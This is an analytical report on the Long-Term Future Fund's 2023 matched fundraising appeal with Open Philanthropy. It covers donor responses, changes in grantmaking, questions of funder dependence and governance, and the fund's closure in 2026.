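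*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) is the most recent meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covers 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers, some on matches and some on rebates, which return part of a gift to the donor. To compare the two, they calculated the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for the charity to receive one dollar. A match of $1 for each $1 cuts the price to 50 cents, and Open Philanthropy's match cut it to 33 cents. (Ratios in the paper put the donor's money first, so "2:1" means $1 from the matcher for every $2 from the donor.) Elasticity measures how strongly giving responds to price, and is the percentage change in giving divided by the percentage change in price.

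They found that the total charities received had an average elasticity of −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates. Most of the match figure is automatic, because the total includes the matcher's money, so it isn't strong evidence that matches motivate donors. A dollar-for-dollar match halves the price of getting $1 to a charity. If donors give what they would have given anyway, the charity's income doubles, and a 100% rise divided by a 50% fall in price is an elasticity of −2.

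The amount donors choose to give is a better measure of their response. Across matches and rebates, the price elasticity of that amount was about −0.50, or −0.29 after Clochard and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Halving the price of giving would raise donors' own giving by 25%, or 14% after the correction. This is close to what Karlan and List found. An earlier review of the experiments, *Matching Schemes and Public Goods* (Epperson and Reif, 2017), also concluded that matches mostly increase the total without reducing what individuals give, though the results depend heavily on context.

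### Would the LTFF's donors have responded the same way?

The people in these experiments had little in common with the LTFF's supporters. Of the 28 studies in the meta-analysis, 12 took place in laboratories, and in 15 the participants gave away money the experimenters had just handed them. Karlan and List left out anyone who had ever given the organisation more than $1,000, and found that matches worked significantly better on people whose previous gifts were below $35. The LTFF was appealing to people who might give thousands of dollars and would publicly discuss where the matching money came from.

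Research on wealthier donors is closer to the LTFF's situation, but the findings are mixed. In a 2016 working paper, *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, Levin, Levitt and List tested more than 5,000 such people during a university's fundraising campaign and concluded that the price of giving was "not unduly important". These donors changed how much they gave but not whether they gave, and often responded late. In the journal version (Levin, Levitt and List 2023), they reported that matching did increase donations, but described their evidence as suggestive. The way of asking may matter more than the offer. In *High-Capacity Donors' Preferences for Charitable Giving*, Alston found that high-income donors at a Texas university did not respond to letters or e-mails. A mailing experiment may therefore be weak evidence about people whom the LTFF's managers offered to talk to personally.

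A match may also increase donations by signalling that a large funder has checked the charity and approved of it. Karlan and List later studied a match of $2 for each $1 that the Gates Foundation offered to donors of TechnoServe, an anti-poverty charity. They thought their results fitted this explanation, but did not rule out others. The signal should have been weaker for the LTFF, because Zabel had told donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. Anyone who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to follow it would have put *r* close to 1, so they would have had less reason to value the match itself.

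The experiments also measure gifts to one charity but usually not what those gifts replaced, a limit that matters more for informed donors. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and former LTFF manager, gave the fund most of what remained of the money Manifund had given him to support projects of his choice. He kept some back for very good opportunities, and admitted that giving the money to an existing grantmaker somewhat defeated the purpose of the scheme. His gift increased the LTFF's income but not the total available for this kind of work. If matched gifts came largely from money that donors had already set aside for AI safety, the match changed who chose the projects more than it changed how many were funded.

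Matches may also reduce later giving. Karlan and List mention an experiment in which students in Zurich who had received a match offer later gave less than those who had not. The LTFF's regular donors, who brought gifts forward in September, might have had less to give afterwards.

Nobody ran an experiment on the LTFF's own match, which began four weeks before the main appeal and overlapped with a well-publicised shortage. One donor on Manifund called the match an additional reason to give, while another, Hubinger, cited the fund's need and its record and did not mention the match. The EAIF is a rough comparison. Its match had the same ratio, cap and deadline, but it had used only 37% of its matching money when the LTFF had used all of its own, so a generous ratio was evidently not enough to fill a cap. If the LTFF's donors were as insensitive to the ratio as Karlan and List's, Open Philanthropy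 could have offered one dollar instead of two for each dollar donated and drawn about the same donations at half the cost, but the fund would then have had $1.75M less to give away.

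## How much was raised, and what happened to the fund's grantmaking?

Donors filled the LTFF's match but left more than 40% of the EAIF's unused. By 13 September 2023, six weeks into the offer, Linch counted about $1.1M for the LTFF and $500,000 for the EAIF, including only money already in the bank and "extremely credible" promises. Open Philanthropy's 2:1 match would bring the totals to $3.3M and $1.5M.

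On 21 December, Zhang added a note to calebp's August announcement saying that the LTFF had reached its cap. The public counter still showed $3.34M of the $3.5M, but he understood that a few gifts not yet listed would cover the difference. Zhang later confirmed on Manifund that the fund had received the full match. This required at least $1.75M from eligible donors, for a total of at least $5.25M. The EAIF had earned $1.3M in matching funds by then, from about $650,000 in donations, and Zhang expected it to miss its cap.

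The EAIF gained ground in the last six weeks. In the fund's next payout report, *March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted about $1.2M from individual donors since the end of August. Open Philanthropy had matched about $1M of this at 2:1, so it owed the EAIF roughly $2M.

| | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Donations forecast without a special effort | $0.7M | $0.4M |
| Given or firmly promised by 13 September | $1.1M | $0.5M |
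| Matched donations by 21 December | $1.75M | $0.65M |
| Matched donations by the end of the offer | $1.75M | about $1M |
| Matching money | $3.5M | about $2M |
| Donations and match together | $5.25M | about $3M |
| Six-month target | $6.2M | $5M |

The LTFF therefore raised at least 85% of its target and the EAIF about 60%. The LTFF's actual figure is higher because the table omits donations made after the matching cap was reached, including those in the last ten days of December.

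The two funds' results were closer when counting only donors' own money. The LTFF had asked for $2.7M and received at least 65% of it, while the EAIF had asked for $1.7M and received 59%. The LTFF lost only $1 for each dollar it fell short, because Open Philanthropy would not have matched those donations, while the EAIF lost $3, including the match. Zhang had also told donors on Manifund that the LTFF's last $1M, which was beyond the match, was not critical.

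Bergal and colleagues had set a longer-term goal of at least $10M for the LTFF over the coming year. The fund secured more than half of that in under five months, but two-thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy's matching offer, which was about to end.

### Checking the totals against other records

Open Philanthropy made two grants in December 2023, worth $5.03M in total. They would have covered the match as it stood on 21 December, but not the final total of about $5.5M. If these grants were the matching payment, Open Philanthropy must have matched the EAIF's later gifts in some other way. The $5.03M is therefore not a reliable measure of the match, and adding it to the $5.5M would probably count most of the money twice.

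Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) lists £4.27M in income to its British charity for grantmaking by all four EA Funds, down from £12.31M the year before. But the LTFF and the EAIF alone raised about $8.25M, or roughly £6.5M, through the match in that year. Much of it must have gone to the American charity, so the fall in British income cannot show how far EA Funds' total income fell.

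British income for EA Funds' grantmaking fell again the next year, to £1.67M, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). One would expect a decline after the match had ended and some donors had brought their gifts forward, but a shift of donations to the American charity would also have reduced British income.

According to the 2024 accounts, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, returned £166,235 that it had not spent from an earlier LTFF grant for an employee. That was more than a month of the fund's ordinary donations in the summer of 2023.

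### Who gave

EA Funds has no public record of all its donations. Its donation page on Manifund shows some of the people who responded, although Zhang expected much of the money to come from elsewhere. The donors included private individuals and regrantors, who receive a budget from Manifund to fund projects of their choice. One regrantor, Hubinger, committed most of his remaining budget. Callum McDougall, another supporter, knew of many great projects applying to the LTFF. Yashvardhan Sharma gave because the fund seemed effective and short of money.

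Adrian Kelly donated because the fund had supported many of his favourite projects, including Manifold Markets. Another user, Marcus Abramovitch, called that grant one of the worst the LTFF had made, because Manifold was a private company with investors. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, replied that it had not yet incorporated when the LTFF supported it, and had received only $22,000 in other grants.

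The Manifold grant also made fundraising on the site awkward, because Manifold was Manifund's parent organisation. Zhang asked Manifund to be cautious about promoting the LTFF. He asked regrantors to disclose any money they had ever received from the fund, and not to donate if they had received some in the past 12 months or were likely to apply in the next 12. These requests protected the fund from the suspicion that people were donating to get grants. But the LTFF supported hundreds of people a year in a small field, so the request not to donate also excluded some people who knew its work best.

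Larger donors are harder to trace. In September, Zhang knew of several such donors, both individuals and institutions other than Open Philanthropy, who were considering a gift, but he left them out of his total. Any money they gave is included in the December figure. Some smaller sums came through other organisations. Giving What We Can passed on £79,979 to the Animal Welfare Fund and the LTFF, and Chen added $25,437 donated through Manifold's charity programme in the first half of 2024, too late for the match.

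### How much of the money was extra?

The LTFF received or was promised the first $1.1M in six weeks and the next $650,000 in 14. Donations after mid-September, a period that included three weeks of December, came in at about $200,000 a month, compared with $120,000 or less before the appeal. This looks like a burst of giving in response to the appeal, followed by a nearly normal rate.

Without the appeal, donors would still have given something, especially in December. A member of the EA Funds team had estimated that December brought in four to five times as much as other months. If the LTFF would otherwise have received $120,000 in each ordinary month, it would have raised about $1.1M to $1.2M between August and January. On that assumption, the appeal and the match added at least $550,000 in donors' own money.

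Zhang, by contrast, had guessed that an ordinary November post would raise $1M to $2M from year-end donors, enough to account for the whole $1.75M. Both estimates are rough, and neither separates the effect of the appeal from that of the match. Most donors did not say which had persuaded them.

It's also unclear how much of the increase was lasting. Zhang thought some regular donors had donated earlier than usual, but gave no figure. A gift moved from December to September didn't increase the year's total, though it reached the fund when money was most useful.

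### Fewer grants of about the same size

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported on the LTFF's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, a period that began before the match and ended two months after it. The fund recommended $6.29M over those 11 months. Its monthly average was about 30% lower than in the previous 16 months, and well short of the $1M a month the managers wanted to spend.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
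|---|---|---|
| Grants recommended | $13.0M | $6.29M |
| Recommended per month | $810,000 | $570,000 |
| Grants paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Number of grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Number paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average grant paid | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

Desk rejections (refusals after a first look, without a full assessment) fell from about a quarter of the fund's combined rejections and approvals before May 2023 to less than a fifth afterwards. The managers were therefore assessing a larger share of applications in full, and they refused most of those.

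The fund made fewer grants but did not make them smaller. Habryka's rule of thumb was to set a researcher's stipend 30% below what the person could earn in industry, and this helped him set a $220,000 stipend for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should pay much less and accept that some talented people would leave. There is no sign that the fund adopted lower pay as a general policy, since the average grant did not fall.

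The fund decided on 825 applications in the 11 months, or 75 a month. That was slightly more than it had received per month in 2022 and fewer than in early 2023, so a surge in applicants does not explain the lower acceptance rate either.

The higher bar could explain nearly all of the fall, even if applicants had not become worse. The fund's estimates imply that about 43% of the grants it would have made in early 2022 would have gone ahead without delay in the summer of 2023. If half of the fully assessed applications had succeeded before, about 22% would have succeeded under the higher bar, close to the actual 23.7%. The figures are this close partly by luck, because the earlier period included some months at the higher bar and the later one included some months after the bar had come down.

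Zhang and colleagues wrote that the bar peaked around September 2023, the month in which Zhang told donors that the fund was no longer very short of money. Both statements can be true, because the fund may not yet have received the money it was promised or the matching money. If Open Philanthropy paid the match through the December grants, two-thirds of the money arrived at the end of the year. A chart on EA Funds' statistics page shows a jump of about $2M for the LTFF in December, which fits this explanation, although a forum user who noticed the jump doubted that the chart was correct.

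The managers later lowered the bar to about 2.5, its level in early 2023. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the increase in funding. They also told donors that the fund would now narrowly accept projects like the ten it had described in November as narrow rejections. Such a project had a good chance of being funded in early 2022, a poor one in autumn 2023, and a reasonable one again by mid-2024.

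Spending did not reach the $1M a month that the managers had associated with this bar. In September, when the fund had secured $3.3M, Zhang calculated that it could spend about $550,000 a month. Another $2M followed, but average monthly spending for the whole period was only slightly higher than that. At least $900,000 must have remained at the end of March 2024, unless the fund used some of it for operating costs. The fund had about $1M in July and raised at least $5.25M during the match, but paid out only $5.36M in the full 11 months, including May and June. It had also approved about $930,000 in grants that it had not yet paid, so much of the remainder may already have been promised to grantees.

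Keeping some money back was consistent with the fund's practice of spreading donations from an unusually good month over the next few. Zhang also wanted a larger reserve so that the fund could continue for longer if donations fell. But some of the money donors gave in response to an urgent appeal probably went unspent for months.

### What the fund still paid for

Grantees included newcomers and people the fund had supported for years. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, received $121,575 to cover a year's work and pay contractors. His videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, but he had published none for about a year. The managers thought his past work had been unusually valuable for its cost. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical safety project. He and his co-authors later published a paper and a test of whether models trained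 to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones, and found that the models often did not.

Gabriel Mukobi's $40,680 grant for a master's degree at Stanford gives some idea of the competition for funding. The managers compared him with MATS graduates near the funding bar, and preferred him because he seemed better at choosing his own direction and would have more support at a university than as an independent researcher. He published several papers, was accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early enough that he didn't need all the money.

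Even when the bar for funding was high, one manager's strong support could still decide a case. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that runs websites and other infrastructure for people interested in AI safety, asked for $99,330. The manager in charge of the application strongly supported it, but two others who studied it were not convinced it was good enough. They worried that the group had taken on too many projects, about 15, and that poor websites might give newcomers a lower opinion of the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

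Some of the results are disputed. The fund had been paying Logan Smith $40,000 every six months, and he and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang thought this work and similar research at Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's version gave others enough evidence to build on. Zhang admitted he lacked the technical knowledge to settle the question. The managers also chose these examples themselves as highlights, so they are better evidence of what the money could achieve than of what it usually achieved.

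### The applicants who went without

If the fund had kept approving half of the applications it assessed in full, it would have approved 336 in the 11 months instead of 159. The difference, 177, is a rough estimate of how many people or projects the higher bar affected. Some of them would have been rejected even at the 2.5 bar, which the managers had chosen before the LTFF itself ran short of money. Others may have reapplied after the fund lowered the bar, and Bergal had expected to make several of the grants on hold after the fundraising ended.

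Nobody has published figures on how many of these applicants found money elsewhere, but some people did. One researcher asked for a year's stipend to study the security risks of new biotechnology, and found another funder for most of the year while the LTFF was still considering the request. The LTFF then paid only the remaining $17,000. Formal referrals to other funders were rare. The LTFF made at least two in the 11 months and two in the 16 months before, so they did not obviously increase during the shortage.

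The MATS graduates were probably among the worst affected. Habryka had warned that their applications could not wait, and by mid-September donors had promised enough to fund all of the $1M group and about half of the $5M group. But the fund's bar for grants was highest around then. The fund made some grants to extend MATS research, but it is unknown how many other graduates gave up on independent work.

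A shortage can also affect people who never apply. One reader of the August announcement was alarmed that one person's earnings could plausibly exceed the fund's budget, and took this as a sign that the field was poorly coordinated. The reader was inclined to look for a well-paid job to be able to donate, and to do only a few hours of safety work a week during the search. This was a reasonable response to the news, and perhaps a useful one, but it would mean less safety research in the short run.

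People also left for reasons other than money. Another commenter wrote that their experience with EA Funds was "a significant part" of their decision to close AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. They had applied to the funds themselves and heard from others who had. The commenter did not describe what had gone wrong. Parikh apologised and offered to talk privately. The comment was posted on the announcement of the match, before the appeal had raised much, so it is better evidence of the fund's older problems with applicants than of harm from the shortage.

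The LTFF's funding shortage eased but did not end. About a year after the match ended, Zhang wrote on Manifund that the fund had distributed the donations and matching money but still could not fund many proposed projects that it expected to do a great deal of good.

### Why the EAIF raised less, and when it ran short

The EAIF did not fill its match, which was as large as the LTFF's, because it started with fewer donors. Open Philanthropy had supplied most of its money in 2022, so the fund had had little need to find other supporters. Parikh's forecast of matched donations to the EAIF was little more than half his forecast for the LTFF, and both funds raised about two and a half times what he forecast.

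The case for the EAIF was also less developed. Both managers quoted at the top of the August appeal were talking about the LTFF, and donors could read a detailed account of what more money for that fund would buy. Linch acknowledged in September that there was no good public information about the EAIF's marginal grants. The EAIF's chair had already left, Parikh was filling in, and the two appeal writers were still reconsidering what the fund was for. They recommended it particularly to donors who believed that building the effective altruism community had been very good for the world, which was probably harder to believe less than a year after FTX failed. Donors did not generally explain why they had passed over the EAIF, so how much each of these reasons mattered is a matter of judgement.

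Their caution did little immediate harm, because the EAIF could not spend what it had. It recommended $1.7M between mid-June 2023 and March 2024, or about $180,000 a month against a target of $800,000. It paid for 41 grants and had about $2.3M in reserve when it published its report. The August appeal had put the EAIF's applications at about 1,000 a year, but the fund decided on only 266 in those nine and a half months. Its acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections, was 28.3%, somewhat above the LTFF's. At the end of 2024, the EAIF had $3.3M available and told donors that it was not short of money.

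In the spring of 2025, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) reported that more donations would now lead to more grants, although its managers had raised their bar for funding slightly. It said that Open Philanthropy had stepped back from some areas and that established organisations were turning to the EAIF instead. The managers had also sought applicants through a forum post, a workshop and direct approaches, which together took less than a week of one person's time. They gave $393,510 to an organisation that trains people for research and policy work, and $280,265 to Ark Philanthropy, a new service advising very wealthy donors. Together, these two grants equalled almost half the total payouts in the fund's 2023–24 report.

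Later that year, Harri Besceli, one of the EAIF's two managers, expected it to grant $2.8M in 2025, or about $230,000 a month. This was a clear increase, but still less than a third of the rate EA Funds had wanted to fund in 2023. That target now looks far too high for the EAIF, which has since narrowed its focus to projects based on the general principles of effective altruism. To continue at the new rate in 2026, the fund needed to raise $1.9M, nearly twice what donors had given towards the match.

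## How dependent was the fund on Open Philanthropy, and did that change?

In early 2023, the LTFF relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its grant money and all of its running costs, and its chair worked for both organisations. Applicants also depended on Open Philanthropy, and some might have hesitated to criticise it. By April 2025, Open Philanthropy no longer paid for any of the LTFF's grants, but it still paid staff who processed them and funded the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was about to absorb EA Funds.

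### Grant money

The fund gave two figures for Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's $7.4M income in 2022: 40% ($3.0M) and 45% ($3.3M). Linch and calebp put Open Philanthropy's share of the EAIF's $10M at 84%, so the two funds together got about two-thirds of their money from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF paid out $12M in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's contribution that year was only about a quarter of that. The rest came from other donors and from savings, although some of those savings had probably come from Open Philanthropy's grant at the end of 2021.

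The match raised the LTFF's share while it lasted and lowered the EAIF's.

| Open Philanthropy's share | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 2022 | 40% or 45% | 84% |
| Donations and match together, up to the cap | 67% | 67% |
| Six-month target, if donors had met it exactly | 56% | 66% |
| New money for grants by April 2025 | None | None |

Open Philanthropy's share is lower under the LTFF's target because the target included $950,000 in donations beyond the cap. To bring the share back down to 45%, donors would have had to give about $2.5M, unmatched, on top of the $5.25M the fund had raised when it reached the cap.

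Over the whole of 2023, Open Philanthropy may have supplied three-quarters of the two funds' money. It awarded EA Funds about $11.5M that year, some of it for running costs. At the rate Parikh reported, other donors would have given about $1.3M between January and July, and they gave another $2.4M in matched donations by 21 December. This estimate leaves out unmatched gifts and any large gifts early in the year, so Open Philanthropy's true share may be lower. Even so, the two funds probably relied on Open Philanthropy at least as heavily in 2023, when they set out to become independent, as in 2022.

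Open Philanthropy's larger share of the income did not give it more control. Under the old system, its staff could respond to decisions they disliked by making the next grant smaller, which gave the fund managers a reason to guess at their views. For the six-month match, Open Philanthropy fixed the rate and the cap in advance, so a grant its staff disliked could not reduce its contribution as long as the funds kept working broadly as before.

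Ordinary donors gained the influence that Open Philanthropy gave up. Until the match reached its cap, a supporter who withdrew a $50,000 gift would have cost the LTFF $150,000, so the managers had good reason to explain themselves in public. They wrote much more than in earlier years, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*. The LTFF had accepted more financial risk in exchange for more freedom to make its own decisions. That was a reasonable trade for six months but would have been a poor one for longer, because Open Philanthropy could decline to renew the match at the end of January 2024.

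The last award that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list for the LTFF's grants or EA Funds' running costs was for running costs alone.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | Grants by the LTFF and the EAIF |
| August 2022 | $573,000 | Running costs |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | Grants by both funds, with $150,000 for running costs |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Grants by both funds, and running costs |
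| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Grants by both funds, and running costs |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | Running costs |

The money awarded in December 2023 was probably the match. After that, the LTFF had to find its grant money elsewhere. In the spring of 2024, Zhang wanted to seek steadier income from institutions and larger individual donors. He expected the funding bar to move more than it had before 2023, because the bar would now depend more on individual donations.

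### Asking for less

The fund appealed to donors again in late 2024, with a much more modest request. In August 2023, it had wanted to spend $1M a month. Zhang now argued that it needed well over $1M a year to do its job at all. He divided a hypothetical $1M about equally between 5 to 10 newcomers in training and 2 to 5 established researchers working outside the AI companies. He called this a minimum, and the fund could have used more.

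Zhang based his case on gaps left by other funders. Most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, opened applications only at certain times or avoided work that might embarrass them. Good Ventures had also announced that it was leaving some areas for reasons other than how much good the work did. The LTFF could take over some of those projects, he wrote, if it had the money. This was a practical benefit of separation, since a fund that depended on Good Ventures' money would have found it awkward to support work Good Ventures had just dropped.

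A reader of the appeal asked why the LTFF still paid for career changes when Open Philanthropy had its own programme for them. The reader thought that each should ideally do what the other could not or would not. Zhang had partly answered this in the appeal, where he said he expected to support fewer people at the very start of their careers and more who already had some training or were changing fields mid-career. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications.

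The fund published another list of hypothetical grants at or just below its funding bar. The nine examples would have cost $566,000 in total, and seven of them concerned AI. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable computer code to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. A reader complained that the list did not show which of the nine would have received money.

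Grantmaking seems to have slowed sharply after that. A forum user who had looked at the fund's website later asked whether it had really granted only $750,000 in 2025. If that figure was complete, the fund was spending at about a ninth of its 2023–24 rate. The real total could be higher, because some grants were private and others may have been late to appear on the site. Even so, by then the fund was limited more by its managers' time than by money, and it still held about $3.7M when it closed, enough for almost five years at $750,000 a year.

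### Running costs

EA Funds' running costs were about $700,000 in the year its four funds paid out $35M, or 2% of the payouts. According to Linch and calebp, 60% to 80% of the running costs went to Effective Ventures' operations team for grant payments, legal work and technology. The rest covered Parikh's salary of about $100,000, contractors, and fund managers at $60 an hour, though many managers worked for free.

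After Open Philanthropy announced the match, Parikh and Zhang proposed that donors to the LTFF and the EAIF contribute about $400,000 a year for each fund towards these costs. Grantees had been getting all of the public's donations, and under the proposal they would get 94 to 97 cents of each dollar. Yet Open Philanthropy was still paying in January 2025, and the $602,000 that Good Ventures lists for that month would have covered most of a year's costs at the 2023 level.

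This tie gave Open Philanthropy less influence than the grant money had. Open Philanthropy could not use it to favour one applicant over another, and EA Funds could have replaced the money fairly easily. The whole $602,000 was equal to about 6% of the $9.9M that the Animal Welfare Fund alone raised in 2025. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn suddenly, though, grants might have stopped for a while, because somebody has to check and pay them.

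The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy also funded, began running EA Funds in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists a grant of $3,406,887 for the Centre's general support in November 2023, paid through the American half of Effective Ventures, and a simultaneous grant to the British half. Open Philanthropy also gave $460,000, and a further sum on the American side, to help the Centre become an independent organisation. The Centre spent $21.8M on operations in 2025, according to Zach and Oscar (2026), its chief executive and chief of staff. The share Open Philanthropy paid can't be worked out from these grants.

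Caleb and colleagues planned for each fund to spend the donations it received only on its own grants, not on the Centre's costs. They did not expect the merger to lead Open Philanthropy to attach any conditions to grantmaking. They also wanted other donors to pay a larger share of the running costs over time, and reported some success with the Animal Welfare Fund. Under this arrangement, Open Philanthropy now supported the LTFF's administration indirectly.

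### The chairs and the board

Claire Zabel supervised both fund chairs, Bergal and the EAIF's Max Daniel, at Open Philanthropy. She also advised Parikh as a member of the Effective Ventures board, which oversaw his project. If Bergal disagreed with Zabel about the LTFF, she was therefore disagreeing with her manager at her paid job, and Parikh would likewise have been disagreeing with one of his project's overseers.

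The overlap in staff came from hiring in a small field, where the people who knew enough to run a fund were also the people Open Philanthropy wanted to employ. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have planned it by sending its staff to run the funds. Bergal had been at the LTFF for ten months when she started at Open Philanthropy, and Daniel had chaired the EAIF for more than a year when he followed her in November 2022. Ending the overlap meant losing experienced chairs who, in such a small field, had no obvious successors.

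Both chairs left, and Parikh said EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone again chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. He added that this was not a strong commitment, and it covered only chairs. When one reader welcomed what they took to be the end of all staff overlap, another pointed out that an Open Philanthropy employee could still be an ordinary fund manager and vote on grants.

A third reader asked whether it would be better to find new chairs before the old ones left. In the autumn of 2023, the LTFF advertised for its first full-time chair, at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. It planned to interview about 30 candidates and give them paid trial tasks, then hire one for a three-month trial. Zhang thought that a well-run LTFF could give away $5M to $15M a year, and that a good chair might add $500,000 to $5M of value a year through better decisions and new donors.

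The search did not produce a permanent chair. By the time Zhang and colleagues published their 2024 payout report, the fund had stopped considering new candidates, and Parikh was chairing it while also running EA Funds. Zhang had joined full-time to work mainly on the LTFF. So the fund had separated itself from Open Philanthropy's staff, but fewer people led it than before.

In early 2026, Zach and Oscar described the LTFF as being in "maintenance mode" until it had a full-time chair. The EAIF and the global health fund were also waiting for chairs. The Animal Welfare Fund was the exception. It had a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, and raised almost as much in 2025 as in the previous three years combined. Zach and Oscar took this as evidence that the other funds could do the same. It is encouraging, but it is only one case, and animal welfare has different donors and competitors.

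### A second fund with the same managers

The LTFF's managers also tried to reach donors who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. On 27 December 2023, they opened the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023), which would support only technical safety research, AI policy and training new people for both. They opened it earlier than planned, before finishing their preparations, so that American donors could give before the end of the tax year. For now, they asked supporters to recommend it privately and not to post links to it.

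The new AI Risk Mitigation Fund was hardly separate from the LTFF in staff or legal status. The two had roughly the same managers, and donations to the new fund through the giving site Every.org went to the American half of Effective Ventures. Its advisory board included people from Open Philanthropy, who would help review past decisions and might comment on particular grants. Such advice is a much weaker form of influence than supervising a fund's chair, and a small field has few qualified advisers. The new fund could, however, offer a different set of donors, and it was still making grants when the LTFF closed.

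### From one superior to another

The LTFF had always answered to someone besides its donors. In a discussion of the vacant chair position, one commenter noted that the Effective Ventures board could presumably dismiss everyone at EA Funds and had at least once held a veto over grants. Another said the board had apparently banned Giving What We Can, a project in the same group, from advertising. Zhang replied that EA Funds made most decisions on its own, but he found the arrangement hard on its staff because Effective Ventures could fire them, yet gave them no money and had no obligation to keep them employed.

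In 2024, EA Funds was planning to leave Effective Ventures, which was winding down. It decided to leave as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, from which it had separated in 2020. Caleb and colleagues explained that a charity that gives money away in several countries is very difficult to set up and run, and they thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside a larger organisation. The merger took effect on 1 July 2025, but the departure from Effective Ventures was delayed and still pending in early 2026.

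The merger caused problems for applicants. EA Funds stopped processing new grants in June and July 2025, and an applicant who wrote after 9 May could not expect the paperwork to begin before August. A more lasting problem was that the Centre ran its own programmes. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that projects competing with those programmes might find it harder to get money, and that they could not entirely rule out bias among grantmakers who now worked for the Centre. They said that the Centre wanted to do good, not to protect itself from competition or criticism, and that they would welcome other funders, but applicants had no assurance beyond these statements.

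The merger is also relevant to applicants' fear of offending their main funder. Nobody seems to have measured whether a separate LTFF made people freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, for example by asking grantees before and after the change. The fund probably made little difference in 2025, because it was making few grants and people who might need Open Philanthropy's money the next year had little reason to count on the LTFF instead. With the fund inside the Centre, applicants could also have a reason to avoid criticising the Centre.

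### Why the managers closed the fund

In August 2026, the managers announced that they were leaving and that the LTFF would close. Over nine years, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35M. Parikh gave his reasons in EA Funds' announcement and said his colleagues might not share all of them.

He began with how the field had changed. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026, several funders were making many grants for technical research, policy work, career changes and efforts to bring people into the field. Two years earlier, Zhang had doubted that this would happen soon. He had seen many proposed replacements fail early. He recalled that people had seriously discussed closing the LTFF as far back as January 2022 because they expected another organisation to take over its open applications, but none had done so by late 2024.

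The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable. Habryka had started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share applications and evaluators. Parikh questioned whether full-time grantmaking was a good way to allocate billions of dollars. The field was short of time to read applications, but he thought it was even shorter of people who could notice an important idea that others had missed and act on it quickly. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing research, so he thought it was difficult for them to develop the judgement needed to back a neglected idea with confidence.

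The LTFF had tried to avoid this by relying on people who did the work themselves and made grants on the side. Those people were slow to answer applicants, and the small grants they handled took a lot of processing. Parikh agreed that dedicated staff were better at that part. His argument therefore supports having both kinds of grantmaker more than abandoning small grants. The managers' choices were consistent with this, since they moved to a platform that would handle the processing and left the full-time job to a new team.

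His last reason was legal. Most of the LTFF's grants caused the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) no trouble, but many of the ones that excited him most did. He mentioned grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy and advocacy, and others that could embarrass CEA or effective altruism. These grants took up a lot of time, and he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

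Three years earlier, some managers had given Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than it asked for, and Parikh was now adjusting his choices to suit the Centre. In both cases, grantmakers learned which projects the organisation above them would find awkward and considered fewer of them. The Centre, at least, was legally responsible for each grant, which Open Philanthropy never was. But by Parikh's account, answering to the Centre instead seems to have limited the LTFF's range more than Open Philanthropy's few formal restrictions had.

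The fund's remaining balance makes it unlikely that a shortage of money forced the decision, but losing Open Philanthropy's grants may have contributed indirectly. With $10M a year, the fund might have attracted a full-time chair in 2024, and losing its largest backer made it a less secure employer. However, no candidate has said so publicly, and Parikh had found it hard to hire good grantmakers even before the match began.

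The closure was also less abrupt than it sounds. Caleb and colleagues had said in 2025 that they would consider renaming a fund if its staff changed a lot, and by early 2026 the Centre expected to relaunch the LTFF with a new name and scope. Parikh explained that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team using the old name would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned.

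### The last $3.7M

The managers planned to give about $2.8M, or three-quarters of the remaining money, in final grants to existing LTFF applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9M would help start the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened on the same day.

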